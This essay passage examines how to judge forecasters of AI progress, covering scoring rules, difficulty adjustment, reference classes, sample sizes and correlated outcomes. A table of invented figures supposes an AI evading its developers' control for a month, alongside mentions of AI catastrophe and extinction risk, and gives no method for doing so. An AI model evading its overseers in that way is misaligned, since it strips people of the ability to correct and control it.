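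The mix of outcomes also affects a forecaster's score. Olsson imagines a meteorologist who always predicts rain, and so is completely reliable on wet days but useless on dry ones. Similarly, an enthusiast who gives a 90% chance to every claim that AI will reach some milestone by a given date would get a Brier score of 0.17 if 80% of the milestones arrive on time, and 0.65 if 20% do. An organiser can produce either result by choosing later or earlier dates. Olsson's remedy is to work out how good a method is when the answer is yes and when it is no, then weight the two results by how probable each answer is. This works for medical tests because doctors often know how common a disease is, but nobody knows what share of all the AI milestones one might ask about will arrive on time.

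The simplest way to correct for difficulty is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. One subtracts the typical score on each question from the forecaster's score, then averages the differences. X gets 0 and Y gets −0.07, where lower is better. Metaculus makes a similar comparison using logarithmic scores.

This correction works well when the same people answer every question, but otherwise the result depends on who answers each one. A score of 0.20 looks excellent on a question where beginners average 0.30, but poor on an equally hard question where specialists average 0.15. Correcting for this requires estimating the forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together. ForecastBench does this with its difficulty-adjusted Brier score. It treats each Brier score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster, a part due to the question, and some noise,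 and fits a statistical model to everyone's forecasts to estimate these parts. Subtracting the question's part, which represents its difficulty, leaves a measure of the forecaster.

A small example shows how this can compare people who have no questions in common:

| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 | Raw average | Compared with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Ben | 0.15 | no answer | 0.15 | 0.05 worse |
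| Carla | no answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 better |

Ben has the best raw average and Carla the worst. But Ana answered both questions, and her scores suggest that the second is harder by 0.20. Ben did worse than Ana on the question they shared and Carla did better, so the adjusted scores put Carla ahead of Ben by 0.10. This adjustment is only right if Ana is equally good at both questions. If the first was about her own speciality and the second was not, the second looked harder only because she knew less about it, and Carla may be no better than Ben. With thousands of forecasts, no single person affects the adjustment this much, but a whole group of forecasters who share a speciality can distort it in the same way.

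Item response models come from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that a student of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))). A student whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of being right. The number *a* determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. If *a* is 3, a student one unit above the difficulty is right 95% of the time and a student one unit below is right 5% of the time. If *a* is 0.1, those figures are 52% and 48%, so the question barely helps show who is better. Since forecasts aren't simply right or wrong, a version for forecasters has to predict scores instead of correct answers.

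Unlike a simple subtraction, these models distinguish two kinds of hard question. Some are hard because they require knowledge that few people have. Others, such as whether a coin will land heads, are hard for everybody and should count for little when comparing forecasters. But estimating *a* as well as *b* for every question takes a lot of forecasts. The basic models also describe each person's ability with one number, so they can't represent results like those of the 2022 tournament, where domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology.

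### Difficulty and other people's errors

All of these methods infer a question's difficulty from how badly people did on it. That is reasonable for an arithmetic test, where the answers are fixed, but errors in forecasting also depend on which outcome happens to occur. Suppose everyone gives an event a 5% chance. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0025 and the question looks very easy. If it does, the penalty is 0.9025 and the same question looks extremely hard, although the forecasters had the same evidence in both cases.

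Shared mistakes cause a bigger problem in AI forecasting. On the tournament's olympiad question, the domain experts' Brier penalty was 0.11 lower than the superforecasters', although both groups had thought a gold medal very unlikely. With a difficulty adjustment, this would count as a very hard question, and the domain experts would get credit for the difference. They deserve some credit, but they were still badly wrong. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the result in 2022, or perhaps the evidence was there and nearly everyone misread it. The adjustment can't distinguish these cases, because it estimates difficulty from other forecasters' errors, which would be the same in both.

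Difficulty-adjusted scores can therefore help show that someone meets the comparative condition, but they provide little evidence about whether that person meets the threshold condition. Evaluators should publish the adjusted score with the raw score on the same questions and the scores of simple rules such as extending the trend.

Bosse and colleagues consider a question suitably difficult if more intelligent forecasters who put in more effort can be expected to do better on it. They generated 1,499 questions automatically and checked that stronger forecasting systems scored better on them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, where lower is better. About 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. The check shows that better forecasters do better on the questions as a group, which would not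 be true of a set of coin tosses. But it requires knowing beforehand which forecasters are better. Other tests rank AI models, but there is no agreed ranking of people who forecast AI.

### Do benchmark questions matter, or do they just resolve?

Bosse and colleagues also wanted their questions to be consequential, but their selection process shows how resolvability can take priority over importance. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and kept about one in nine. To be kept, a question needed the top rating for quality, lack of ambiguity and automatic resolvability. No filter tested whether the answer would matter. To get consequential questions, they relied on their source material, news articles and revenue forecasts for large companies. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and rated 25 as resolvable but trivial or otherwise uninteresting.

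There are good reasons to insist on questions that resolve. Even with help from AI, a careful person took an average of 13 minutes to settle each question checked by hand in Bosse and colleagues' study. Benchmark scores take much less work to check, because AI companies usually publish them when they release a model. This is probably the main reason benchmarks make up so much of the record on AI forecasting, since hardly anyone needs to know next year's score on a set of mathematics problems for its own sake.

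Benchmarks may still matter as signs of something else. A system that does well in hacking competitions may be able to attack real networks, and a government might want a year's warning of that. But then the important question is about attacks, and the benchmark question should count only as much as it helps answer that one. The respondents to the 2025 survey forecast several benchmarks well but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, so forecasting benchmarks accurately doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts of what they are supposed to indicate.

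Conditional trees are a way of choosing short-range questions by how much they bear on a long-range one. An interviewer starts with a distant outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and asks an expert to name an event in the next few years that would change their forecast of it. The expert then gives the probability of the nearer event, the probability of extinction if that event happens, and the probability of extinction if it doesn't. The interviewer can repeat the process along each branch, asking which later event would matter most if the first has happened, and which if it hasn't.

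These numbers can be used to measure how informative a question is. If the nearer event has probability *q*, and the long-range forecast would become *u* if the event happened and *v* if it didn't, the expected squared change in the forecast is *q*(1 − *q*)(*u* − *v*)². This is also how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve their Brier score on the long-range question. The table gives invented figures for someone who currently puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%.

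| Nearer event | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark record passes 90% next year | 50% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 0.000025 |
| An AI evades its developers' control for a month by 2030 | 20% | 26% | 6% | 0.0064 |
| An AI kills a million people next year | 0.1% | 60% | 9.95% | 0.00025 |

The third event would change this person's mind the most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth much less than asking about the second. The benchmark question has the most uncertain answer but is worth the least, because neither answer would change this person's mind much.

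In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a test of the method. Its interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. By their estimates, the questions from the trees that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most popular questions are apparently a poor guide to long-range risk, at least in these forecasters' judgment.

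The test measured how far eight people expected to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether they would be right to do so. If they misunderstand how AI might cause a catastrophe, they will find the wrong questions informative. The comparison was also fairly easy to win, because people on forecasting platforms don't usually write questions to shed light on extinction.

A question can be informative about the future but useless for comparing forecasters. If two people both give the second event in the table a 20% chance, they will get the same score whatever happens, even if the answer greatly changes their views on catastrophe. To learn which of them to trust about the long run, evaluators need questions that resolve sooner and that the two forecasters answer differently because of their long-range views. Suppose someone who is worried about catastrophe gives the event 40% and someone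 who isn't gives it 5%. Their penalties are 0.36 and 0.90 if it happens, and 0.16 and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The AI Digest survey suggested that benchmark questions seldom separate people this way.

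## Reliable at what kind of forecast?

A good score shows that someone forecast a particular set of questions well. Anyone who relies on that score for a new question assumes that the new forecast is of the same kind as the old ones, but every forecast belongs to many kinds at once. A superforecaster's estimate of when artificial general intelligence will arrive is also a forecast about AI and a forecast about the distant future. Superforecasters have a good record on most subjects, a poor one on AI, and almost no record on forecasts that look decades ahead.

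### The generality problem

Reliabilists have the same difficulty with ordinary beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman called Smith who looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The events in her eyes and brain that lead to this belief happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process can have one, and these events belong to countless types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She is also recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable, and identifying a tree through a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane, which usually fails. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory has no consequences for Smith's belief.

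Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. First, it must be a general rule, because someone who picks the type case by case can always get the verdict they want. They compare this to explaining that a horse won because it was "the suitable type" of horse, then using a list of winners to work out which type is suitable. Second, the rule must give plausible verdicts. Third, it must depend on success rates. A philosopher could recognise only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, and get sensible results, but those results would depend on the quality of the evidence rather than on success rates. Conee and Feldman think the prospects of meeting all three conditions are "worse than bleak".

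People can easily choose how to classify a forecast after they know whether it was right. A superforecaster's admirers can credit superforecasting for a correct forecast about AI but call AI a special case if the forecast is wrong.

Statisticians call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and people in these classes die at different rates. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem affects nearly every account of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. He suggests treating probabilities as conditional from the start. The runner then has one chance of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and neither is his "real" chance. That may settle what probabilities are, but an insurer still has to decide what to charge him.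 Someone choosing a forecaster similarly has to decide how much accuracy to expect, even though the forecaster's accuracy may differ from one class of forecasts to another.

### Rules for choosing the type

In *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, Comesaña proposes defining the type by the belief and the evidence it is based on. In Smith's case, the type would be believing that there is a maple nearby on the basis of that particular visual experience. Comesaña describes evidence as a person's mental states, without first judging whether it is good evidence, so success rates still matter. Because a type of process may occur only a few times and succeed or fail by chance, he considers defining reliability as the objective probability that the belief is true given the evidence.

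This rule is precise, but it gives little help with a forecast of general intelligence. Nobody else will have exactly the evidence that a given forecaster has in 2026, and the event will either happen by the deadline or not, so there is no success rate to look up. That leaves only the objective probability of the event given the evidence, which is what the forecaster was trying to estimate, and an observer could check that estimate only by making a better one.

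The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erik Olsson's proposal to sort ways of forming beliefs into the types that ordinary people use. People asked to name an object overwhelmingly choose a word of middling generality, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". In one psychological study, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word. Olsson thinks people may classify ways of forming beliefs similarly. Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asking how the characters had reached them. The participants tended to choose the same verbs, and the more reliable they thought a process was, the more they considered the resulting belief justified.

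A label that people agree on may still cover both good and bad judgements. Conee and Feldman made this objection earlier, against everyday types in general. A hasty glance, for example, can tell someone that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. People would probably classify a forecast by who made it, such as a superforecaster or an AI researcher, and these labels may reflect reputation more than accuracy on the question at hand.

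Jack Lyons instead uses psychology to define the type as the complete procedure by which the mind processed the information, together with any psychological conditions that affect how well the procedure works. Smith's type would be something like recognising objects from a certain pattern on the retina, in a certain light and with a certain amount of attention. It would not include the colour of her socks, which has no effect on her vision.

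Classifying forecasters by their procedure would distinguish a superforecaster who starts with how often similar events have happened from one who starts with a theory. But nobody can write down the whole procedure that led a person to say 30%. The same procedure can also work on one subject and fail on another. Conee and Feldman give the example of someone who always judges the theme of a philosophy article from its last paragraph, which works only if the author states the theme there. Similarly, starting with past frequencies works well for frequent events such as elections and badly for events that have never happened.

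Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody’s problem*, replies that other theories of justification need a solution to the problem just as much. He describes a doctor, Sandra, who has to judge whether a heart attack patient is likely to die within 30 days. She knows that a simple model using blood pressure, age and heart rhythm predicts this more reliably than doctors do, so she uses it and concludes that the patient is at low risk. Her belief is clearly justified, and it is justified because she knows the model is reliable. Any theory that accepts this must explain why the model's success rate counts, rather than the success rate of any other type of judgement that hers belongs to.

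We can't let people choose the type by which their own reliability is judged. In Bishop's example, Paula spends an afternoon doing a few thousand simple sums, then spends the last five minutes before five o'clock forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five are true. A forecaster does much the same thing if they answer hundreds of questions about elections and exchange rates, add one about general intelligence, and then cite their overall score.

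Bishop gives good reason to think that giving up reliabilism won't remove the problem. He doesn't solve it, though, and a government still has to decide whether a forecaster is more like Sandra or more like Paula.

Goldman has more recently replied that people often judge a process reliable without being able to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can see that she has a reliable way of shooting, even if he can't say exactly what it is. This works as long as Geraldine keeps taking similar shots, but if she moves to twice the distance, Henry can't tell from her earlier shots whether the 80% still applies.

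### A forecast of general intelligence by 2035

Suppose that in 2026 a superforecaster gives a 30% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist by the end of 2035. Assume also that everyone has agreed on a definition and on who will apply it. This forecast belongs to several types, and the table shows what we might conclude about it from the track records of four of them.

| Type | What is known about the type | Verdict on the 30% |
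|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster's judgement | Superforecasters stayed accurate about world politics for years | Take it at face value |
| Forecast of AI | Superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to four AI results that occurred | Probably too low |
| Long-range forecast | Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over such periods | Unknown |
| Forecast of an unprecedented event | Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold that it won, but Metaculus users were right to give it 1% for a Millennium problem by July 2025 | Depends on which events one includes |

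The choice of category can make a large practical difference. Suppose that events to which superforecasters give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time across all subjects, but 60% of the time when the subject is AI. If superforecasters give general intelligence a 30% chance, that forecast is calibrated when judged by their record across all subjects, but 30 percentage points too low when judged by their record on AI. A government that would start preparing only if general intelligence were more likely than not would start at once if it used the AI record, and do nothing if it used the overall record.

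Unprecedented events are an especially hard type to define, because any event is unprecedented if described in enough detail. An artificial general intelligence would be the first machine of its kind, but it would also be one more technology that arrived decades after people started working on it. Most things that have never happened won't happen by a given date, so a forecaster who gives all of them a low probability will usually score well. That record wouldn't show whether the forecaster could identify the few that are about to happen.

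Narrowing the type of forecast makes the past cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them. The closest match would be superforecasters' long-range forecasts of unprecedented events in AI, but none of those made ten years ahead has resolved. The alternative is to use a broader type and look for evidence that accuracy in one part of it carries over to another.

### From months to decades

Luke Muehlhauser looked for such evidence in a review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that makes long-range forecasts about its own work. He found it hard to learn much about how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Other forecasts were precise, but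 the statistics needed to check them were missing or contradictory.

Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. Often nobody had planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it also had problems, and it produced some odd verdicts because it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. His review therefore mainly shows how little anyone knows about long-range forecasts, and it gives no reason to think that they are usually bad.

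The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project identified the first superforecasters. Most of its questions closed within one to six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at putting the probability on the right side of 50%. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods. But the longest of these forecasts covered only about a year, and the end of 2035 is about nine years away, so their accuracy could still fade over the remaining eight.

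In an earlier project, Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics for forecasts covering up to 25 years. By 2005, most of the "long-term" forecasts he could score were for three to five years. Tetlock has said that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance by five years out, though Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than Tetlock's statement had led him to expect.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on longer forecasts from the same research, including some made 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had shown no advantage at short range. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose a long-range forecaster by short-range results on the same topic. However, the study deliberately covered things that change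 slowly, and for most countries the correct forecast is no change. AI has been changing quickly, so a forecaster can't rely on the status quo in the same way.

There is less evidence about forecasts of AI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so even someone who assumed that accurate short-run forecasters are also accurate over decades would not have known which view to adopt.

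### From other subjects to AI

Forecasting systems are a useful test of whether skill carries over to new subjects, because they can answer large numbers of questions about almost anything. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap between their scores at least as large as the one observed, and in the same direction, about 41% of the time.

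ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Some ask about published statistics, such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require a judgement about a one-off event. Cassi AI's system now ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast on those as well. But superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions.

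Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. It points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. It also argues that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are just questions about statistics in another form. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, since it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but these objections are reasonable.

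The most important objection is that systems could copy the market price, which they were shown for many of the market questions. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of the forecasters tested on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had clearly beaten it, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

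So it is unclear what type of process these scores measure. A system that works out its own forecasts might do well on a question nobody has asked before, while one that mostly repeats market prices needs a market and will be wrong whenever the market is. The two could have the same ForecastBench score but very different chances of being right about general intelligence.

Contests on Metaculus avoid some of these problems because professional forecasters still take part and the systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over the best systems shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The best systems therefore seem to be nearly level with the professionals on short-range questions. Such rapid change raises what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the temporality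 problem, which is that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another. Weather forecasting, for example, is more reliable now than it was 20 years ago. A system's average score over the past two years may be a poor guide to how good its current version is.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that builds forecasting systems, thinks their main advantage is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says a system can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week, and can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. That would explain why systems do well on many subjects, but it is also a reason to doubt that they will do as well on general intelligence, which has no historical frequency to look up.

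There is some direct evidence that skill at one kind of forecast doesn't always carry over to another. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the conditional form.

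Alexander's other example is AI progress. If he is right that it is a forecasting anomaly, a good general forecasting record is a poor guide to how well someone will forecast AI.

Experts who deny that there is an anomaly can best argue that even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and that errors about AI tend to occur together. The four AI results that surprised superforecasters in the 2022 tournament weren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' own numbers, which would be overwhelming evidence that something was wrong with their methods. If they depended entirely on the same thing, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability superforecasters gave to the least likely result. That is still a bad miss, but a good forecaster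 could occasionally make one like it.

People also notice surprises more than accurate forecasts, such as the one AI Digest respondents made for RE-Bench. These points are a good defence after one bad year, but a weaker one after several in a row.

Forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI between Steinhardt's first contest and the Millennium problems in 2026, even though by the later forecasts they had seen their earlier errors and could have corrected for them. This is enough evidence to stop treating a good general forecasting record as enough to qualify someone to forecast AI capabilities.

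"Forecasting of AI" may itself be too broad a category. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records on AI mostly earned them on technical questions, by taking steady exponential trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. One of Nardo's examples is Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that programs for predicting text would become chatbots and then agents, but got most of its political and cultural forecasts wrong. A single scenario is weak evidence, but the AI Digest respondents similarly forecast benchmarks well and company revenues badly.

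Nardo's examples also suggest that AI capabilities are not especially hard to predict. A method that works badly for predicting politics may work well for predicting AI capabilities. A forecast for 2035 probably requires skill at predicting both, because the result will depend partly on technical trends and partly on whether governments restrict AI and investors keep funding it.

### Choosing the type from evidence

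James Beebe has proposed a rule that evaluators could apply to forecasters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one starts with the broadest class of beliefs that come from the same kind of mental procedure, then keeps dividing the class until no further division changes the success rate. By this rule, evaluators should separate superforecasters' forecasts of AI capabilities from their forecasts of politics, because accuracy differs between them. They should ignore the day of the week a forecast was made, unless accuracy differs by day too.

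Julien Dutant and Olsson object that the rule may not pick out a single type, or may keep dividing until every class contains only successes or only failures. Calling a belief reliable would then mean only that it was true. Evaluators would soon run into this problem, because if they try enough ways of dividing a short record, one will separate the hits from the misses by luck. They can guard against this by checking each division against new questions. If forecasts made on Tuesdays did better last year by chance, they probably won't do better next year.

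A listener can also combine the records for different types of forecast. Suppose again that events to which superforecasters give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time across all subjects, but that six out of ten such events about AI have happened. The listener could count the general record as 20 more AI forecasts, six of which came true. That makes 12 out of 30, so the listener would read a 30% forecast about AI as 40%. Counting the general record as only five AI forecasts would give 50%, and counting it as 100 would give about 33%. The choice of weight matters less as results on AI accumulate. If 60 out of 100 AI events had happened instead of six out of ten, weights of 5, 20 and 100 would give about 59%, 55% and 45%.

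For general intelligence by 2035, there are no results of the narrowest type, so any estimate of a forecaster's reliability depends mostly on how the broader types are weighted. The evidence supports treating AI capabilities separately from politics. It can't yet show whether forecasts for nine years ahead belong in the same category as forecasts for one year ahead, or whether general intelligence is similar enough to what people have already forecast.

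Someone who thinks general intelligence will come from the same trends that raised benchmark scores will group it with the benchmarks, where forecasters mostly guessed too low, and will adjust the superforecaster's 30% upward. Someone who thinks the hardest obstacles are ones that benchmarks don't measure may instead group it with the many failed predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s, and adjust the 30% downward. Both choose a type of forecast partly based on what they already believe about when general intelligence will arrive, so neither can use the forecaster's record on that type as independent support for that belief.

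## How many outcomes does it take to show that a forecaster is good?

A forecaster's record may contain too few outcomes to separate skill from luck, even when it covers the right kind of question. Showing that one good forecaster is slightly better than another takes hundreds of independent questions, and questions about AI are far from independent.

### The number of questions

Suppose Dina's probabilities are typically 10 percentage points away from the true chances of the events she forecasts, and Omar's are 17 points away. Aldous (2019) explains in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that the expected gap between two forecasters' Brier scores is the gap between the average squared errors in their probabilities. Those averages are about 0.01 for Dina and 0.03 for Omar, so Dina's score should be better by about 0.02.

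That advantage is almost impossible to detect from a single question. If Dina's and Omar's errors are unrelated and most of the events have close to an even chance of happening, the difference between their scores on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.2, ten times the average difference.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two AI models on the same test. It works equally well for two people who answer the same forecasting questions:

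n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / d²

Here *d* is the average difference one hopes to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, which means that two equally good forecasters will look different only 5% of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means that the test will detect a real difference of size *d* four times out of five. For Dina and Omar, this gives:

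n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0004 = 784

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a gap of 0.01 would take 3,136 questions, and a gap of 0.05 about 125. The number also depends on how much the forecasters disagree. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that the standard deviation *s* can't be larger than the typical difference between their probabilities. If two forecasters usually differ by only 10 points, *s* is at most 0.1, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes at most 196 questions.

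With 100 independent questions, Omar would still beat Dina about 16% of the time. With 38 questions, the number that had resolved by mid-2025 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, he would beat her about 27% of the time. At that sample size, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.09 or more.

Showing that a forecaster knows something takes fewer outcomes. Forecaster B, who gave every event 80% or 20% and was perfectly calibrated, beats a constant 50% by 0.09 on average. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.24, so about 56 independent questions would be enough. But beating 50% doesn't show how close B's probabilities are to the true chances, because a score also depends on how unpredictable the events were. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) calls it "a deep question" whether a forecaster's absolute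 error can be estimated. Outcomes are therefore better evidence for the comparative condition than for a threshold that requires probabilities close to the true ones.

### Why 100 AI questions may be worth nine

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions provide only as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent questions. The table gives the equivalent number for other cases.

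| Correlation | 38 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 28 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between questions is 0.1, no number of them can provide more evidence than 10 independent questions. For them to provide as much evidence as 784 independent questions, the correlation would have to be below about 0.0013.

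Nobody has a good estimate of the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably well above zero. Companies test the same few leading models on most benchmarks, so one improvement in training can raise many scores at once. Progress on nearly all benchmarks also depends on the supply of chips and the money to buy them. A single new model can settle a dozen questions on the day it is released.

Correlation between outcomes matters most when two forecasters disagree in the same direction every time. Suppose an optimist gives each of 100 AI milestones a 60% chance of arriving on time and a sceptic gives each one 40%. The optimist's penalty is 0.20 lower for each milestone that arrives on time and 0.20 higher for each one that doesn't. If 70 arrive on time, the optimist's average penalty is 0.08 lower. If the outcomes were independent, chance would typically move the difference between their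 averages by only 0.02, so a gap of 0.08 would be overwhelming evidence that the optimist is better. With a correlation of 0.1, chance would typically move it by 0.066, and two equally good forecasters would end up at least 0.08 apart more than a fifth of the time. The optimist's 70 successes may all reflect a single correct judgement about the speed of AI progress.

Data from a single period can't distinguish these possibilities. Evaluators can reduce the problem by scoring forecasts from several periods, including some when progress slowed. They can also ask forecasters which of two benchmarks will rise faster, because general acceleration doesn't automatically favour the optimist there.

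Researchers who test AI models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and allowing for this made the margin of error three times as large. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated each of 36 programming tasks 13 times. The 13 repetitions gave as much information as one to about five independent results, depending on the model and the outcome measured.

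### A single catastrophe

Some of the most important forecasts concern events that can happen only once. One can still compare two forecasters of such an event by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it.

Suppose a worried forecaster gives an AI disaster a 10% chance of happening this year and a calm one gives it 1%. A disaster would favour the worried forecaster by 10 to 1 (0.10/0.01), while a year without one would favour the calm forecaster by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90). Someone who began by thinking the two were equally likely to be right would become 91% confident in the worried forecaster after a disaster, but only 52% confident in the calm one after a quiet year. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about 24 quiet years to favour the calm forecaster by 10 to 1.

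If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be alive to observe the outcome that would favour the worried forecaster. Suppose the true risk is 10% a year, as the worried forecaster says. Humanity then has a 35% chance of surviving ten years, and if it does, the evidence will favour the calm forecaster by 2.6 to 1.

Survival is much stronger evidence against someone who was nearly certain of extinction than against someone who thought it unlikely. If one person gives extinction by 2035 a 99% chance and another gives it 1%, humanity's survival to 2036 favours the second forecast by 99 to 1. Outcomes can therefore discredit confident predictions of imminent extinction, but they can hardly test a claim that the risk is 10%.

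A scoring rule designed for rare events, such as earthquakes, doesn't solve this. The one MacKay describes gives a forecaster one minus the probability they stated and, if the event happens, adds the logarithm of that probability, which is negative. The forecaster expects the best score by stating their real opinion, even when the probability is tiny. But the scores can't show whether that opinion is accurate until enough earthquakes have happened, and extinction can't happen enough times for such a test.

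### Luck among many forecasters

If 200 equally good forecasters are each compared with the average at the 5% level, about five of them will look significantly better by luck. To keep the chance of even one such mistake at 5%, an evaluator would have to set a much stricter standard for each forecaster. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would then take about 2,000 independent questions instead of 784.

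Picking the winner of a tournament can be even less reliable. Aldous simulated one in which 300 contestants, with typical errors ranging evenly from zero to 30 percentage points, answered 100 questions. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

This is because the best contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities and so received nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants deviated from the true probabilities in different ways. Most scored worse as a result, but in a large field a few happened to deviate mostly towards the actual outcomes. When Aldous made every contestant less accurate, the better ones became more likely to win, though by less than one might expect.

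MacKay won the University of York mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 points per match. By his rule of thumb, the winner's margin over the 64 matches must exceed 0.02 points per match for us to be almost certain that the winner is the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

Aldous warns that his simulation is unrealistic because the contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters share much of their evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI. The winner may simply be whoever departed furthest from the consensus in the direction that events took. Winning one tournament is then a poor guide to performance in the next, when events may go the other way.

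Evaluators can check for luck by choosing the best forecasters on one set of questions and testing them on another. Those who were only lucky will usually fall back towards the average. In research that Aldous cites, the superforecasters passed such a test, staying accurate for two years after their selection. Evaluators could test forecasters of AI in the same way, but they would need new questions that don't all depend on the same trend as the old ones.

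### Passing a test without knowing anything

The calculations so far assume that forecasters give their honest opinions, but contests can tempt them to do otherwise. MacKay points out that if only the winner gets a prize, people just behind the leader near the end have a reason to exaggerate. When he was leading in 2010, he switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. Economists and statisticians have studied the extreme case by asking how well someone could do if they knew how they would be tested but nothing about the subject.

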